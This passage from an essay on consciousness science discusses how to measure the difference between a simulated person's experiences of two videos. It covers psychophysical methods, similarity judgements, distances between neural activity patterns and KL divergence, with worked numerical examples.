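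D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) built Meta's TRIBE by combining existing AI models of text, sound and video, and training the combination to predict human fMRI responses across the whole brain. TRIBE won a 2025 competition among 263 teams to predict brain activity.

Its successor, TRIBE v2, draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) repeats classic experiments on the program instead of on people. Given pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, the program predicted activity in the areas that respond to each in real brains. It also predicted the right areas for speech. Its predictions for new people were closer to the group's average response than most members' own scans were.

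To compare the two videos, the experimenter would give the program each clip with its sound and a transcript of any speech. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) did something similar with the first minute of YouTube videos. For each second, TRIBE predicted the activity at 20,484 points on the cortex, or about 1.2 million numbers for a one-minute video. The experimenter could compare the numbers for the man's video with those for the cat's to see where and when they differed. The areas for faces and speech should be more active during the man's video.

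The YouTube experiment also shows the danger of summarising too much. It used a single number for the overall strength of the predicted activity in each second, and this number did not predict which moments viewers replayed. Two videos could easily activate different areas with the same overall strength.

These programs don't simulate a person, however well they work. TRIBE v2 has no hunger, plans or childhood memories, and it can't answer questions about the input it has just processed. D'Ascoli and colleagues point out that it treats the brain as a passive observer, leaves out touch, smell and balance, and can't capture the millisecond timing of neurons. The mouse program doesn't control a mouse's movements, so someone has to supply them as input.

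A functionalist has a further reason to distinguish them from the simulated woman. Her simulation reproduces the steps by which one brain state leads to the next. TRIBE predicts the changes in blood oxygen that result from those steps, but it uses a different process, which relies on AI models that other researchers trained for other purposes. Similarly, a program can predict when a kettle will boil without simulating the movement of the water. Even a perfect prediction of the woman's brain scan would therefore give a functionalist little reason to think that the program had her experience.

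### A second, a minute and an hour

A second after the videos start to differ, the simulated woman has seen a face in one run and a cat in the other, but she probably still has the same half-finished thought about her phone call. After a minute, she has heard about the tomatoes in one run and laughed at the cat in the other. After an hour, she might be planning a vegetable patch in one run and wondering whether to get a kitten in the other, though her hunger would have grown in both.

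At first only the inputs to the two runs differ. After that, the simulation's states usually differ too, so each new second of video reaches a slightly different woman in each run. If the experimenter switched both screens to black after a minute, the states would still differ even though the inputs were the same again.

How quickly the difference grows depends on how long its effects last. As a very rough model, suppose each second of video adds 1 to the difference, and a fixed share k of the existing difference survives from each second to the next. If d(t) is the difference after t seconds, then d(0) = 0 and d(t+1) = k × d(t) + 1.

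| Share that survives each second | After 1 second | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 45 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but its rows plausibly describe different parts of the mind. Her visual experience depends mostly on the last second or so of video, so differences in it soon stop growing. An emotion or a train of thought lasts longer. Memories can last for years, although people forget too much for the bottom row to be realistic.

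A difference in memory isn't always a difference in experience. After the hour, the woman in one run knows a lot about tomatoes, but if she isn't thinking about them, this knowledge may not affect her experience at that moment. The states of the two runs could therefore keep diverging while the momentary experiences did not. If both screens then showed the same weather forecast, the two experiences might become quite similar again. They could differ once more if the forecaster mentioned frost and the woman who had learned about tomatoes started worrying about her seedlings.

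The thoughts that a film prompts are harder to study than its sights and sounds, but *Mapping patterns of thought onto brain activity during movie-watching* (Wallace, Mckeown and colleagues, 2025) relates what people think during a film to their brain activity. With the simulated woman, the experimenter could ask at any point what she was thinking and then return to a saved state.

Over an hour, though, chance also has more time to affect the woman's experience. She might remember to make her phone call in one run of the cat video and forget in another. If she rang her sister and they argued, that could change her experience more than swapping the cat for the man would, so repeating the runs with different random seeds is even more important for an hour than for a minute.

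## Measuring difference by people's judgements

The experimenter could also ask the woman how different the two minutes were. Psychologists have asked people to compare lights, sounds and weights since the nineteenth century, and have several methods for turning the answers into numbers. The oldest methods work best on differences so small that people sometimes miss them, so they are less suited to comparing a man with a cat, a difference nobody would miss.

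### Counting just-noticeable differences

In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensations in units of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects at a stated rate, such as three times out of four. He measured a large difference by counting the just-noticeable differences within it.

Suppose someone can just detect a 2% increase in a lamp's brightness. Starting from a brightness of 100, the next noticeable levels are 102 and 104.04. After n steps the brightness is 100 × 1.02ⁿ, which reaches 200 after 35 steps. Going from 200 to 400 takes another 35 steps, although the lamp's output rises by twice as much. On Fechner's method, the two doublings are equal differences in sensation.

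Measuring a large difference by counting just-noticeable steps assumes that every step feels equally large and that large differences are sums of small ones. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, it also implies that people perceive differences of every size through the same mechanisms.

### Confusion rates

In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparison that uses people's mistakes. The same sound seems slightly louder on one occasion than on another. If a listener's impressions of two sounds each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, psychologists call the distance between the two averages d′ (pronounced "d prime").

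If the experimenter plays both sounds in random order and asks which was louder, the listener makes a mistake whenever the softer sound happens to give the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so:

- proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)
- d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(proportion correct)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If the listener is right 76% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.76) is about 0.71, and d′ is 1.

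| d′ | Correct answers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 76% | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 92% | 1 in 13 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1 in 430 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 1 in 90,000 |

The method would work for two versions of the cat video with slightly different colours, but not for the man and the cat, which are too easy to tell apart. If the experimenter asked the woman 1,000 times which clip had the cat in it and she never made a mistake, her true error rate would probably be below 3 in 1,000, so d′ would be at least 3.9. But the result would fit a d′ of 10 or 1,000 equally well. She would also never confuse the man with an avalanche, so the experimenter couldn't tell from her accuracy whether the cat or the avalanche is further from the man.

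The experimenter could ask a simulated person far more often, but that wouldn't help much. At a d′ of 10, she would confuse the two clips about once in 1.3 trillion trials, and she would give the wrong answer much more often because she had misheard the question. The experimenter could instead blur both clips until she started to make mistakes, but then the result would describe the difference between her experiences of the blurred clips, not of the originals.

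### A chain from the man to the cat

The experimenter would need a chain of intermediate clips to count the just-noticeable steps between the two videos. A video editor could turn the man into the cat so gradually that the woman could barely tell each clip from the next. But the count would depend on the chain. A direct fade from the man to the cat might take 80 steps, while a chain that turns him into a boy, then a boy in a cat costume and then a cat might take 300.

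The natural rule is to use the shortest chain. Colour scientists have followed it since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, as Brainard explains in *Proximity matters*. They measure the size of a just-noticeable step at each point in a space of colours, then define the distance between two colours as the length of the shortest path between them. Mathematicians call such a space Riemannian.

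For videos, nobody could search through all the possible chains. The rule also allows a chain to darken any clip gradually to a black screen and then brighten into any other clip. If each half takes 50 steps, no two clips can be more than 100 steps apart, however little they have in common. A chain that avoids the black screen might pass through something half man and half cat, which could disturb the woman more than either video.

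Measuring a large difference by counting small steps fails even for colour, which is a much easier case. *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* (Bujack, Teti and colleagues, 2022) reports that large colour differences look smaller than the sum of the small differences they contain. Participants saw three greys at a time and judged which of two was more like the third. The researchers fitted two models to the answers, one in which differences along the line of greys had to add up and one in which a large difference could be smaller than the sum. The second model predicted people's answers considerably better.

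For example, dark grey might differ from mid-grey by 1, and mid-grey from light grey by 1, while dark grey differs from light grey by only 1.6. These numbers still fit the definition of a metric, because the direct distance is no longer than the distance through mid-grey (1 + 1 = 2). But someone who counted steps would overestimate the difference between dark and light grey as 2.

Brainard points out two weaknesses in the study. It did not test its assumption that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys. It also pooled many people's answers, and a pattern in the pooled answers may not hold for each person.

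Stark, Turton and Bujack repeated the test with colours in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*. They asked 755 people about sets of three colours along a line from green to pink and another from blue to orange. Large differences again looked smaller than the sum of their parts, but not to the same extent on both lines. A correction that the researchers fitted to one line worked less well on the other, so no single formula seems able to repair the step count. (The researchers told participants after each answer whether it was right, presumably according to the standard colour formula. That should have pulled people towards the formula, so it probably doesn't explain why they departed from it.)

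*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* finds that ordinary geometry describes small colour differences well, but notes that judgements of larger ones do not follow its rules. Three numbers are enough to specify any colour match, compared with millions for a video, yet *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* notes that colour still has no generally accepted measure of perceived difference.

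### Rating large differences

The simplest way to measure a large difference is to ask people to rate it. *Words are all you need?* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 videos, which make 4,950 pairs. People rated how similar the activities in each pair were, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar).

Ratings don't require anyone to confuse two clips, but a scale has a lowest score, so pairs that differ by different amounts can get the same rating. The man and the cat might get a 0 for similarity, and so might the man and the avalanche. People also use scales differently, so one person's 2 may be another person's 4. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives this as a reason to prefer the odd-one-out task, in which people see three items and choose the one least like the others, without rating anything.

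The disadvantage of asking about sets of three is the number of questions. A hundred clips make 161,700 sets of three, over 30 times the number of pairs. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) uses ratings partly for this reason.

### What one triplet shows

Suppose that 100 people watch the man talking, another man singing and the cat playing, and 90 of them pick the cat as the odd one out. In effect, these 90 people have said that the speaker and the singer are the most similar pair. So for most of the group:

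- the speaker is closer to the singer than to the cat
- the singer is closer to the speaker than to the cat

This is the kind of ordering that "very different" seems to need, but it doesn't show how large any of the differences are. If the distance between the speaker and the singer is 1, each man's distance from the cat could be 1.1 or 50. The 90% measures how reliably people choose the cat, so it doesn't mean that the cat is 90% different.

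The triplet also doesn't show which man is closer to the cat. If seven of the other ten people chose the singer and three chose the speaker, that would weakly suggest the cat is closer to the speaker, but a seven-to-three split could easily be luck. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) measures agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. With this split, the chance is 0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03², or about 82%.

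If all 100 people had picked the cat, accuracy would in a sense have reached its ceiling again. Including clips that people find harder to group avoids this problem. People might group a talking parrot with the man because it talks or with the cat because it is an animal, and their disagreements would help to show how different the three are from one another.

The choice of third clip also affects the result. If people saw the man, the cat and a waterfall, most would probably pick the waterfall as the odd one out, making the man and the cat the most similar pair. One common measure of similarity is how often two clips are the closer pair across many third clips. The man and the cat would score high in a collection of landscapes and low in a collection of people talking. The score therefore depends on the collection, and nobody has a list of all possible videos from which to choose a fair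 collection.

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* collects separate votes for different aspects of the same images. If the speaker and the cat were in the same living room and the singer was on a stage, people asked only about the setting should pick the singer as the odd one out.

### Turning choices into distances

Difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003, uses such choices to estimate more than an ordering. Suppose three clips of the cat run from calm to frantic, and the experimenter asks whether the calm and middle clips differ more than the middle and frantic clips do. Nobody confuses the clips themselves, but people hesitate over which difference is larger, and this hesitation provides the information that the confusion rates lacked.

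The method gives each clip a position on a line and assumes that a person chooses the larger gap unless random noise changes the answer. If three clips have positions 0, 1 and 3, the gaps between neighbouring clips are 1 and 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a person should call the second gap larger with probability Φ(2 − 1), or 84% of the time. In practice the positions are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make people's actual answers most likely. The fitted positions can show that one gap is about twice as large as another.

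This depends on the clips lying along a line, as a series of greys does. The man and the cat don't belong to any obvious series. Multidimensional scaling, an older method, allows more than one dimension. It represents each item as a point and makes the distances between points match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. If the speaker and singer differ by 1 and each differs from the cat by 4, the three clips form a long thin triangle. They can't fit on a line, because the largest distance would have to equal the sum of the other two. A looser version preserves only the order of the dissimilarities, as closely as possible, and Brainard suggests it when ordinary distances may be misleading.

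*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes how this kind of procedure produces a map of colours, using people's judgements alone to place them in a lopsided cone with the hues in a circle. Maps like this have no natural unit, so doubling every distance gives an equally good map. If the model is right, they can show that the man is four times as far from the cat as from the singer, but they can't give an absolute distance between any two of them.

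People don't have to judge every triplet. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) cites a rule that about 2 × d × n × ln(n) triplets should be enough to place n items in d dimensions. For 10 images on a line, that is 46. To allow for noisy answers, the researchers asked each participant about 144. For 100 videos in 10 dimensions, the rule gives about 9,200, or 6% of all possible triplets.

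### The largest collections of judgements

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection of these judgements for natural images. In the experiment, 12,340 people made 4.70 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three pictures drawn from a set of 1,854 objects. Even these choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

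To find structure in the choices, Hebart and colleagues gave each object a non-negative weight on each of a set of dimensions. Multiplying two objects' weights on each dimension and adding the results gives their similarity. The most similar pair in a triplet is the one people are most likely to leave together. A computer adjusted the weights to predict as many choices as possible while keeping most weights near zero.

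*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau, 2025) applies the same method to videos. In its results, eating combines the dimensions "mouth" and "food", and kissing combines "mouth" and "interaction". Suppose slicing vegetables involves only "food", and every nonzero weight is 1. Eating then has a similarity of 1 to both kissing and slicing, while kissing and slicing have a similarity of 0. The model raises e to the power of each similarity, which gives 2.72, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. It predicts that 42% of people will pick slicing as the odd one out, 42% kissing and 16% eating.

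| Collection | Items | Choices | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebart and colleagues | 1,854 objects in photographs | 4.70 million | 66 |
| Bockes and colleagues | 768 one-second videos | 1.25 million | 28 |

The objects differed on dimensions such as how colourful or plant-like they were, and the videos on dimensions such as craft, sport, speaking and water. The number of dimensions found is not a count of the dimensions of experience, since it changes with the data and the analysis. An earlier analysis of 1.46 million of the object choices found 49 dimensions, and the number rose to 66 with more data. The number for videos also depends on a setting that controls how strongly the program pushes weights towards zero.

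People also disagreed a lot. For triplets of objects that many people judged, a perfect model based on other people's choices would predict about 68% of answers, compared with 33% for guessing. But when the same person saw the same triplet again, the two answers matched 86% of the time. Memory probably explains some of this consistency, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between people, which favours collecting all the answers from one person, as the experimenter could with the simulated woman.

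For the videos, agreement between people was 57%. Bockes and colleagues had also discarded over a third of the choices because people answered too fast or too often chose the same position on the screen. Their clips would be a poor guide to the two minutes in question. They show only human actions, so there are no cats, and they last one second and have no sound, so a clip of a man talking about his garden would show his mouth moving but leave out what he said.

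Other collections use longer clips but far fewer judgements. In *A data-driven investigation of human action representations* (2023), Dima, Hebart and Isik had people arrange three-second videos inside a circle on a screen, with similar ones close together. The researchers found nine or ten dimensions in these arrangements, including eating, work and being outdoors. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting.

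Garcia and Isik also tested whether computer programs could predict the choices. A program given only written captions for the clips did slightly better than any program that analysed the videos, at least until the researchers trained some of the video programs on people's choices. The caption program explained 13% of the variation in how similar people found the clips. Because the data were noisy, no program could be expected to explain much more than 21%.

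People making such judgements may be comparing what the clips are about, not how it felt to watch them. Someone who had never seen the clips could pick the odd one out from "a man talks", "a man sings" and "a cat plays", and someone who has seen them may answer in the same way. After training, the best video program reached 17%, and the trained programs picked up some things that the captions had missed, so people seem to use more than a caption. But the experimenter would have to tell the woman to compare the two minutes as she experienced them, and would have no easy way to check that she had.

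### Mapping experiences themselves

The qualia-structure programme of Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues treats people's comparisons between experiences as evidence about qualia, the ways experiences feel. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*. People find it hard to describe what red is like, but easy to say that it is more like orange than like blue. With enough comparisons, a researcher can identify red by its relations to all the other colours. Tsuchiya and colleagues support this approach with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in the branch of mathematics called category theory. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the other objects in its category fully characterise it.

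The theorem doesn't show that similarity ratings capture all the relevant relations. Hendren and colleagues, who favour integrated information theory, also accept that the method gets harder to use as experiences get richer. Two faces can be alike in size, colour or mood, and the person rating them has to weigh these against one another. A minute of video has many more aspects to weigh than a face. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose repeating the procedure with objects, scenes and eventually whole moments of experience. So far, most of the work concerns simpler things such as colours.

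According to Hendren and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya adds magnitude and spread, two measures of how diverse a set of experiences is. Both estimate the effective number of distinguishable items in a set, and Kusano and colleagues tried them on colours and words for emotions. The standard definition of spread divides 1 by each item's total similarity to everything in the set, including itself, and adds up the results. Two items at distance d have a similarity of e⁻ᵈ.

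Suppose the speaker and the singer are 0.5 apart, and each is 3 from the cat. Each man contributes 1 / (1 + 0.61 + 0.05) = 0.60, so together they count as little more than one item. The cat contributes 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.91, which brings the spread to about 2.1. If every distance doubled, the spread would rise to about 2.5, so the result depends on the unit of distance, which the similarity judgements don't supply.

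These indices describe a whole set, so they can't replace a distance between the man and the cat. An experimenter could use them to test, for example, whether the moments in the woman's minute with the cat were more varied than those in her minute with the man.

### When judgements do not behave like distances

Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity often does not behave like distance. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but his participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. People also say that a portrait resembles its sitter, but rarely that the sitter resembles the portrait.

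Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. Similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with those that only one of them has:

similarity of A to B = shared features − α × (features only A has) − β × (features only B has)

If α is larger than β, the features that only the starting item has count for more than those that only the other item has. Suppose the man's video and a famous gardening programme share three features, the video has one feature of its own, and the programme has four. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the video to the programme is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, while the similarity of the programme to the video is 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. A researcher could average the two, but that hides the asymmetry without explaining it. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues suggest keeping the asymmetry by drawing relations between experiences as arrows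 that can differ in each direction.

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on what else is present. Evers and Lakens (2014) explain in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* that people use some features to sort things into groups, and that things in the same group then seem more alike. If the woman saw the man and the cat among videos of landscapes, she might group them as living things and find them more similar than she would among videos of people. But a shift in her choices wouldn't always show that her sense of similarity had changed. If she had to choose the clip most like the man's, adding another option could take choices away from one of the original ones.

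Judgements can also break the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A video of the man talking with the cat on his lap would be similar to both originals. If the woman rated each of those differences as 1 and the difference between the man and the cat as 5, the detour through the combined video would have a length of 2, which is shorter than the direct route. A metric allows a large difference to be smaller than the sum of its parts, as large colour differences are, but not greater. The failure may come from the scale, though. If the zero on her scale is arbitrary, the experimenter can add 3 to every rating, which makes the detour and the direct route both 8.

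These problems make me doubt that there is one correct number for how different two videos seem. I have less doubt that people can judge which pairs seem more different than others. Few people would rate two clips of the same cat as further apart than the video of the man and the video of the cat, whichever direction they compared them in. A separate question is whether the experiences themselves have distances between them, or only people's judgements do.

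### Asking a simulated person

If the experimenter restores the woman to her saved state before playing each video, she can't compare the man with the cat. Restoring her erases her memory of the first video, so at the end of each run she has seen only one of them.

Both clips therefore have to play within one run:

1. Restore the saved state and choose a random seed.
2. Play the man's video, a short blank screen and the cat's video.
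3. Ask how different the two minutes were for her.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat with the clips in the opposite order, and then with other seeds and other clips.

This has large advantages over an experiment with living people, because every trial would begin from the same state. With 100 one-minute clips, both orders and ten seconds for each answer, the 4,950 pairs would take about 15 days of simulated time. She would never get tired, because she would experience only the two minutes and ten seconds of a single trial. Asking her the same question 100 times with one seed would produce the same answer every time, but with different seeds the experimenter could see how often she picks the cat, without pooling answers from different people.

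An accurate simulation's answers would show how the living woman would compare the two videos even if, as some theories hold, the simulation has no experiences.

The drawback is that she has to remember the earlier clip. Hendren and colleagues say that similarity judgements need little working memory, which is plausible for two patches of colour side by side but less so for two minutes of video. By the time she answers, she may remember only "something about tomatoes" from the clip of the man, and she would be comparing the clip of the cat with that vague memory. Playing both videos at once on a split screen would reduce the delay, but she would then have one experience of a divided screen instead of the two experiences that the experimenter wanted to compare.

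The clips would also start from different states. In the original case, both videos start from s(0), but here only the man's does, and the cat's starts from whatever state the man's video left her in. If his talk about gardening was dull, she might enjoy the cat more than she otherwise would. Reversing the order lets the experimenter see how much this matters, but averaging the two orders wouldn't necessarily give the same result as two viewings that both start from s(0).

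The experimenter could avoid the problem by showing one clip in each of two separate runs and asking the same questions at the end of both. The woman might rate her amusement at 2 out of 10 after the man and 8 after the cat, and her hunger at 5 both times. Such ratings are hard to compare between two people, but both runs start from the same woman, with the same habits in using a scale. But the differences would cover only what the experimenter had thought to ask about, and to combine them into one number, someone would still have to decide how many points of amusement count as much as a point of hunger.

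Another option is to have her compare each video with a third clip, such as a waterfall, in separate runs. If she rates the difference between the man and the waterfall as 5 and between the cat and the waterfall as 4, and if these ratings behave like distances, then the man and the cat differ by at least 1 and at most 9. That range is too wide to be useful, but more clips would narrow it. She would still have to remember one clip while judging the other.

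With any of these methods, a useful check would be to play the cat video twice in one run and ask her how different the two minutes were. She might rate the difference 2 out of 10 just because repetition made the second minute duller. A 3 for the difference between the man and the cat could then be mostly due to the order of the clips, while a 9 would be hard to explain that way.

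## Distances computed from brain states and computations

The simulated woman can compare two minutes only if she remembers both, but the experimenter doesn't need her memory. The computer can store the state of every simulated cell throughout each run, and the experimenter can calculate a distance between the two records. There are many formulas for this distance, and they give different results.

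A formula that measures how different the two minutes felt should register the differences she feels, even if they involve few cells, and ignore those she doesn't, such as a change in the circuits that regulate her heartbeat. Its result shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices by the programmer, such as whether to store voltages in volts or millivolts, or to treat a neuron as one unit or a hundred.

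### Distances between patterns of activity

Suppose that three neurons fire at rates A = (5, 1, 0) at one moment of the man's video and B = (1, 5, 0) at the matching moment of the cat's. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between A and B:

√((5 − 1)² + (1 − 5)² + (0 − 0)²) = √32 = 5.66

Cosine distance compares the proportions of the two patterns and ignores their overall strength. To calculate it, the experimenter multiplies each neuron's two rates, adds up the results, divides by the lengths of both patterns, and subtracts the answer from 1:

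1 − (5×1 + 1×5 + 0×0) / (√26 × √26) = 1 − 10/26 = 0.62

Correlation distance is the same calculation after subtracting each pattern's average rate from every neuron. The three distances react differently when the experimenter includes more of the brain:

| | Three neurons | Plus ten that fire at 5 in both runs | Plus ten that are silent in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
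| Cosine | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Correlation | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

If the ten neurons that fire at 5 produce her hunger and the pressure of the chair, Euclidean distance measures how much of her experience changed, regardless of how much stayed the same. Cosine distance is closer to measuring the share of the whole that changed, and by that measure the two moments are almost identical. The choice of formula therefore depends on whether the unchanged background should count. If the ten neurons regulate her heartbeat instead, they shouldn't affect the result, but cosine distance still falls to 0.06. Correlation distance changes even when the extra neurons don't fire in either run.

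Cosine and correlation distance also miss some differences that she would feel. Suppose a mild toothache produces the pattern (1, 2, 3) and a severe one produces (2, 4, 6). The second pattern is twice the first, so both distances are 0, while the Euclidean distance is 3.74.

Euclidean distance depends heavily on how the programmer describes the brain. If the simulation stored the first neuron as a hundred compartments, each with the same value as the whole neuron, that neuron would contribute 1,600 to the sum of squares instead of 16. The distance between A and B would rise from 5.66 to 40.2, although nothing about the woman had changed.

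Comparing whole minutes adds a problem with timing. Suppose a neuron fires only when the cat leaps, and its rates over four seconds are 0, 5, 0, 0. If the cat leaps a second later, the rates are 0, 0, 5, 0, and the Euclidean distance between the two sequences is 7.07. If the cat never leaps, the distance from the original is only 5. Delaying the leap therefore counts as a bigger change than removing it. The experimenter could shift one record in time to find the best match with the other, but would then have to choose how much delay to ignore.

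### Allowing for noise

Even when the video stays the same, the woman's states vary with the random seed. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring each difference against the usual amount of variation. In its simplest form, the experimenter divides each neuron's difference by that neuron's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the first two neurons have standard deviations of 4 and 1, then A and B differ by:

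(4/4)² + (4/1)² = 1 + 16 = 17

The full version also accounts for neurons that tend to vary together. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for brain scans, where neighbouring measurements often share noise.

Mahalanobis distance solves some of the problems with arbitrary units. Switching from volts to millivolts multiplies the difference and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the distance stays the same. A hundred compartments that always have the same value as each other count only once.

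This distance measures how easily an ideal observer could tell two patterns apart. It is close to the d′ that psychologists calculate from people's mistakes, but it is calculated from the cells and so has no ceiling. Its drawback is that two patterns can be easy to tell apart without feeling very different. If a heartbeat circuit is so regular that its rate varies by only 0.01, a shift of 0.1 contributes (0.1/0.01)² = 100 to the distance, far more than the 17 for A and B, even though the simulated person doesn't feel the shift.

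Noise also makes most distances too large. Suppose a neuron's true rate is the same for both videos, but noise makes the measured difference +1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared difference is always 1, although the true answer is 0. If the experimenter instead measures the difference in two independent sets of runs and multiplies the results, the product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0. If the true difference were 3, the measured differences would be 4 or 2, and the products would average 9, the correct squared distance. The "crossnobis" distance combines this method with the Mahalanobis correction. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that it is sometimes negative, and that replacing negative values with zeros would make the average too high again.

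Cross-validation is useful even when the experimenter can read the simulation's states exactly. If the same cat video were run with two batches of random seeds, an ordinary formula would give a distance above 0 because the seeds differ. The cross-validated formula would give 0 on average, so a distance reliably above 0 would come from changing the video.

Correlation distance is especially misleading when the activity patterns are mostly noise. If two stimuli hardly affect a brain region, the correlation between its two patterns is about 0, so the distance is about 1. Two black screens could therefore seem far apart in an area that responds to faces, even though nobody could tell from that area's activity which screen the woman was watching.

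### Comparing distances with judgements

The experimenter could compare the calculated distances with the woman's own judgements to find out which formula comes closest to her experience. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method that can do this. A researcher calculates the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli and puts the distances in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that such a table shows which distinctions a brain region emphasises and which it plays down. The researcher then compares the table with one from another source, such as people's ratings.

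Here are invented distances for two brain regions, with the woman's ratings of the same clips:

| Pair of clips | Region that separates people from animals | Region that responds to loudness | Her ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man speaking, man singing | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Man speaking, cat | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Man singing, cat | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The first region's distances correlate with her ratings at 0.99, and the second region's at −0.03. A real test would need many more than three pairs of clips.

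The method doesn't require matching individual neurons. *Representational geometry* notes that parts of one person's brain are hard to match to parts of another's, or to units of a computer model, whereas two tables about the same stimuli have the same rows and columns. The woman has the same simulated neurons in both runs, so this matters less for comparing the runs than for comparing her with the living woman, or with ratings, which don't describe neurons.

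Some distances measured in real brains follow people's judgements of similarity. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review, reports that for unfamiliar shapes, distances in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, followed viewers' judgements more closely than they followed differences between pixels. Hebart and colleagues compared their millions of odd-one-out choices with brain scans and found the closest match in the same area and a neighbouring one on the underside of the brain. In recordings of the brain's magnetic field, a match appeared within 80 to 100 milliseconds of a picture coming on and lasted for at least half a second.

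This method could also work without the simulated woman having to remember a whole minute, because she could compare short clips played close together. The experimenter could find the formula and brain regions whose distances best match her answers, test them on clips that weren't used to choose them, and then apply them to the two separate runs.

Computed distances could match her ratings well and still mismeasure how much her experience changes. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* states the basic assumption that similar content produces similar response patterns. But a process that she never experiences could also distinguish people from animals, and its distances would match her ratings just as well. A formula that works for short clips might miss what makes a minute of talk about failed tomatoes different from a second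 of it. Comparing tables by correlation also ignores their overall scale, so distances twice as large would fit equally well.

### Divergence between policies

McLean's *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* discusses Chalmers's example of replacing neurons with silicon chips and asks whether consciousness might gradually fade. A commenter thinks the puzzle disappears if one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure, to quantify how far the new brain's firing diverges from the firing that would otherwise have happened.

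The commenter then extends the idea to policies, which in machine learning give the probability of each action in each situation. When researchers retrain a program for a new task but want it to remain much the same agent, they can penalise it for diverging from its old policy. The commenter mentions a program for the board game Diplomacy, where acting like a human player is important.

If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an outcome x in two conditions, the KL divergence of P from Q is:

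KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

For example, the experimenter might ask the woman, over many runs with different seeds, whether she would watch the video again. Suppose she says yes in 90% of runs after the cat and 50% after the man. The divergence of the cat answers from the man answers is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

In the other direction it is 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a metric, though adding the two directions together makes it symmetrical.

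The result depends greatly on the question. If the experimenter asks what she saw, she will say "a cat" after the cat video and almost never after the man's. The divergence is about 20 bits if she says it by mistake once in a million runs after the man's video, about 30 bits if she says it once in a billion, and infinite if she never does. These numbers reflect how rarely she misspeaks. A policy covers every possible situation, so the experimenter would also have to decide how much weight to give each question. She would answer most questions, such as what her sister's name is, the same way after either video.

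Behaviour can also differ a lot when experience hardly does. For example, the man could read out a different phone number for a garden centre in each of two versions of his video. If the woman writes the number down, her answers to "What was the number?" will differ between the versions in nearly every run, but the two minutes will have felt almost the same. A twinge of toothache, on the other hand, changes her experience, but if she has forgotten it by the end of the video, it may not affect anything she does afterwards.

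Measuring firing instead of behaviour would pick up the twinge. For neurons that spike at random around an average rate, van den Bosch and colleagues give a formula for the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Each neuron contributes the difference between its two rates multiplied by the difference between their natural logarithms. A change from 1 spike to 5 contributes 4 × ln(5/1) = 6.4, while a change from 46 to 50 contributes 4 × ln(50/46) = 0.33. Four extra spikes are easier to detect in a quiet neuron than in a busy one, but the formula doesn't show that they feel like more.

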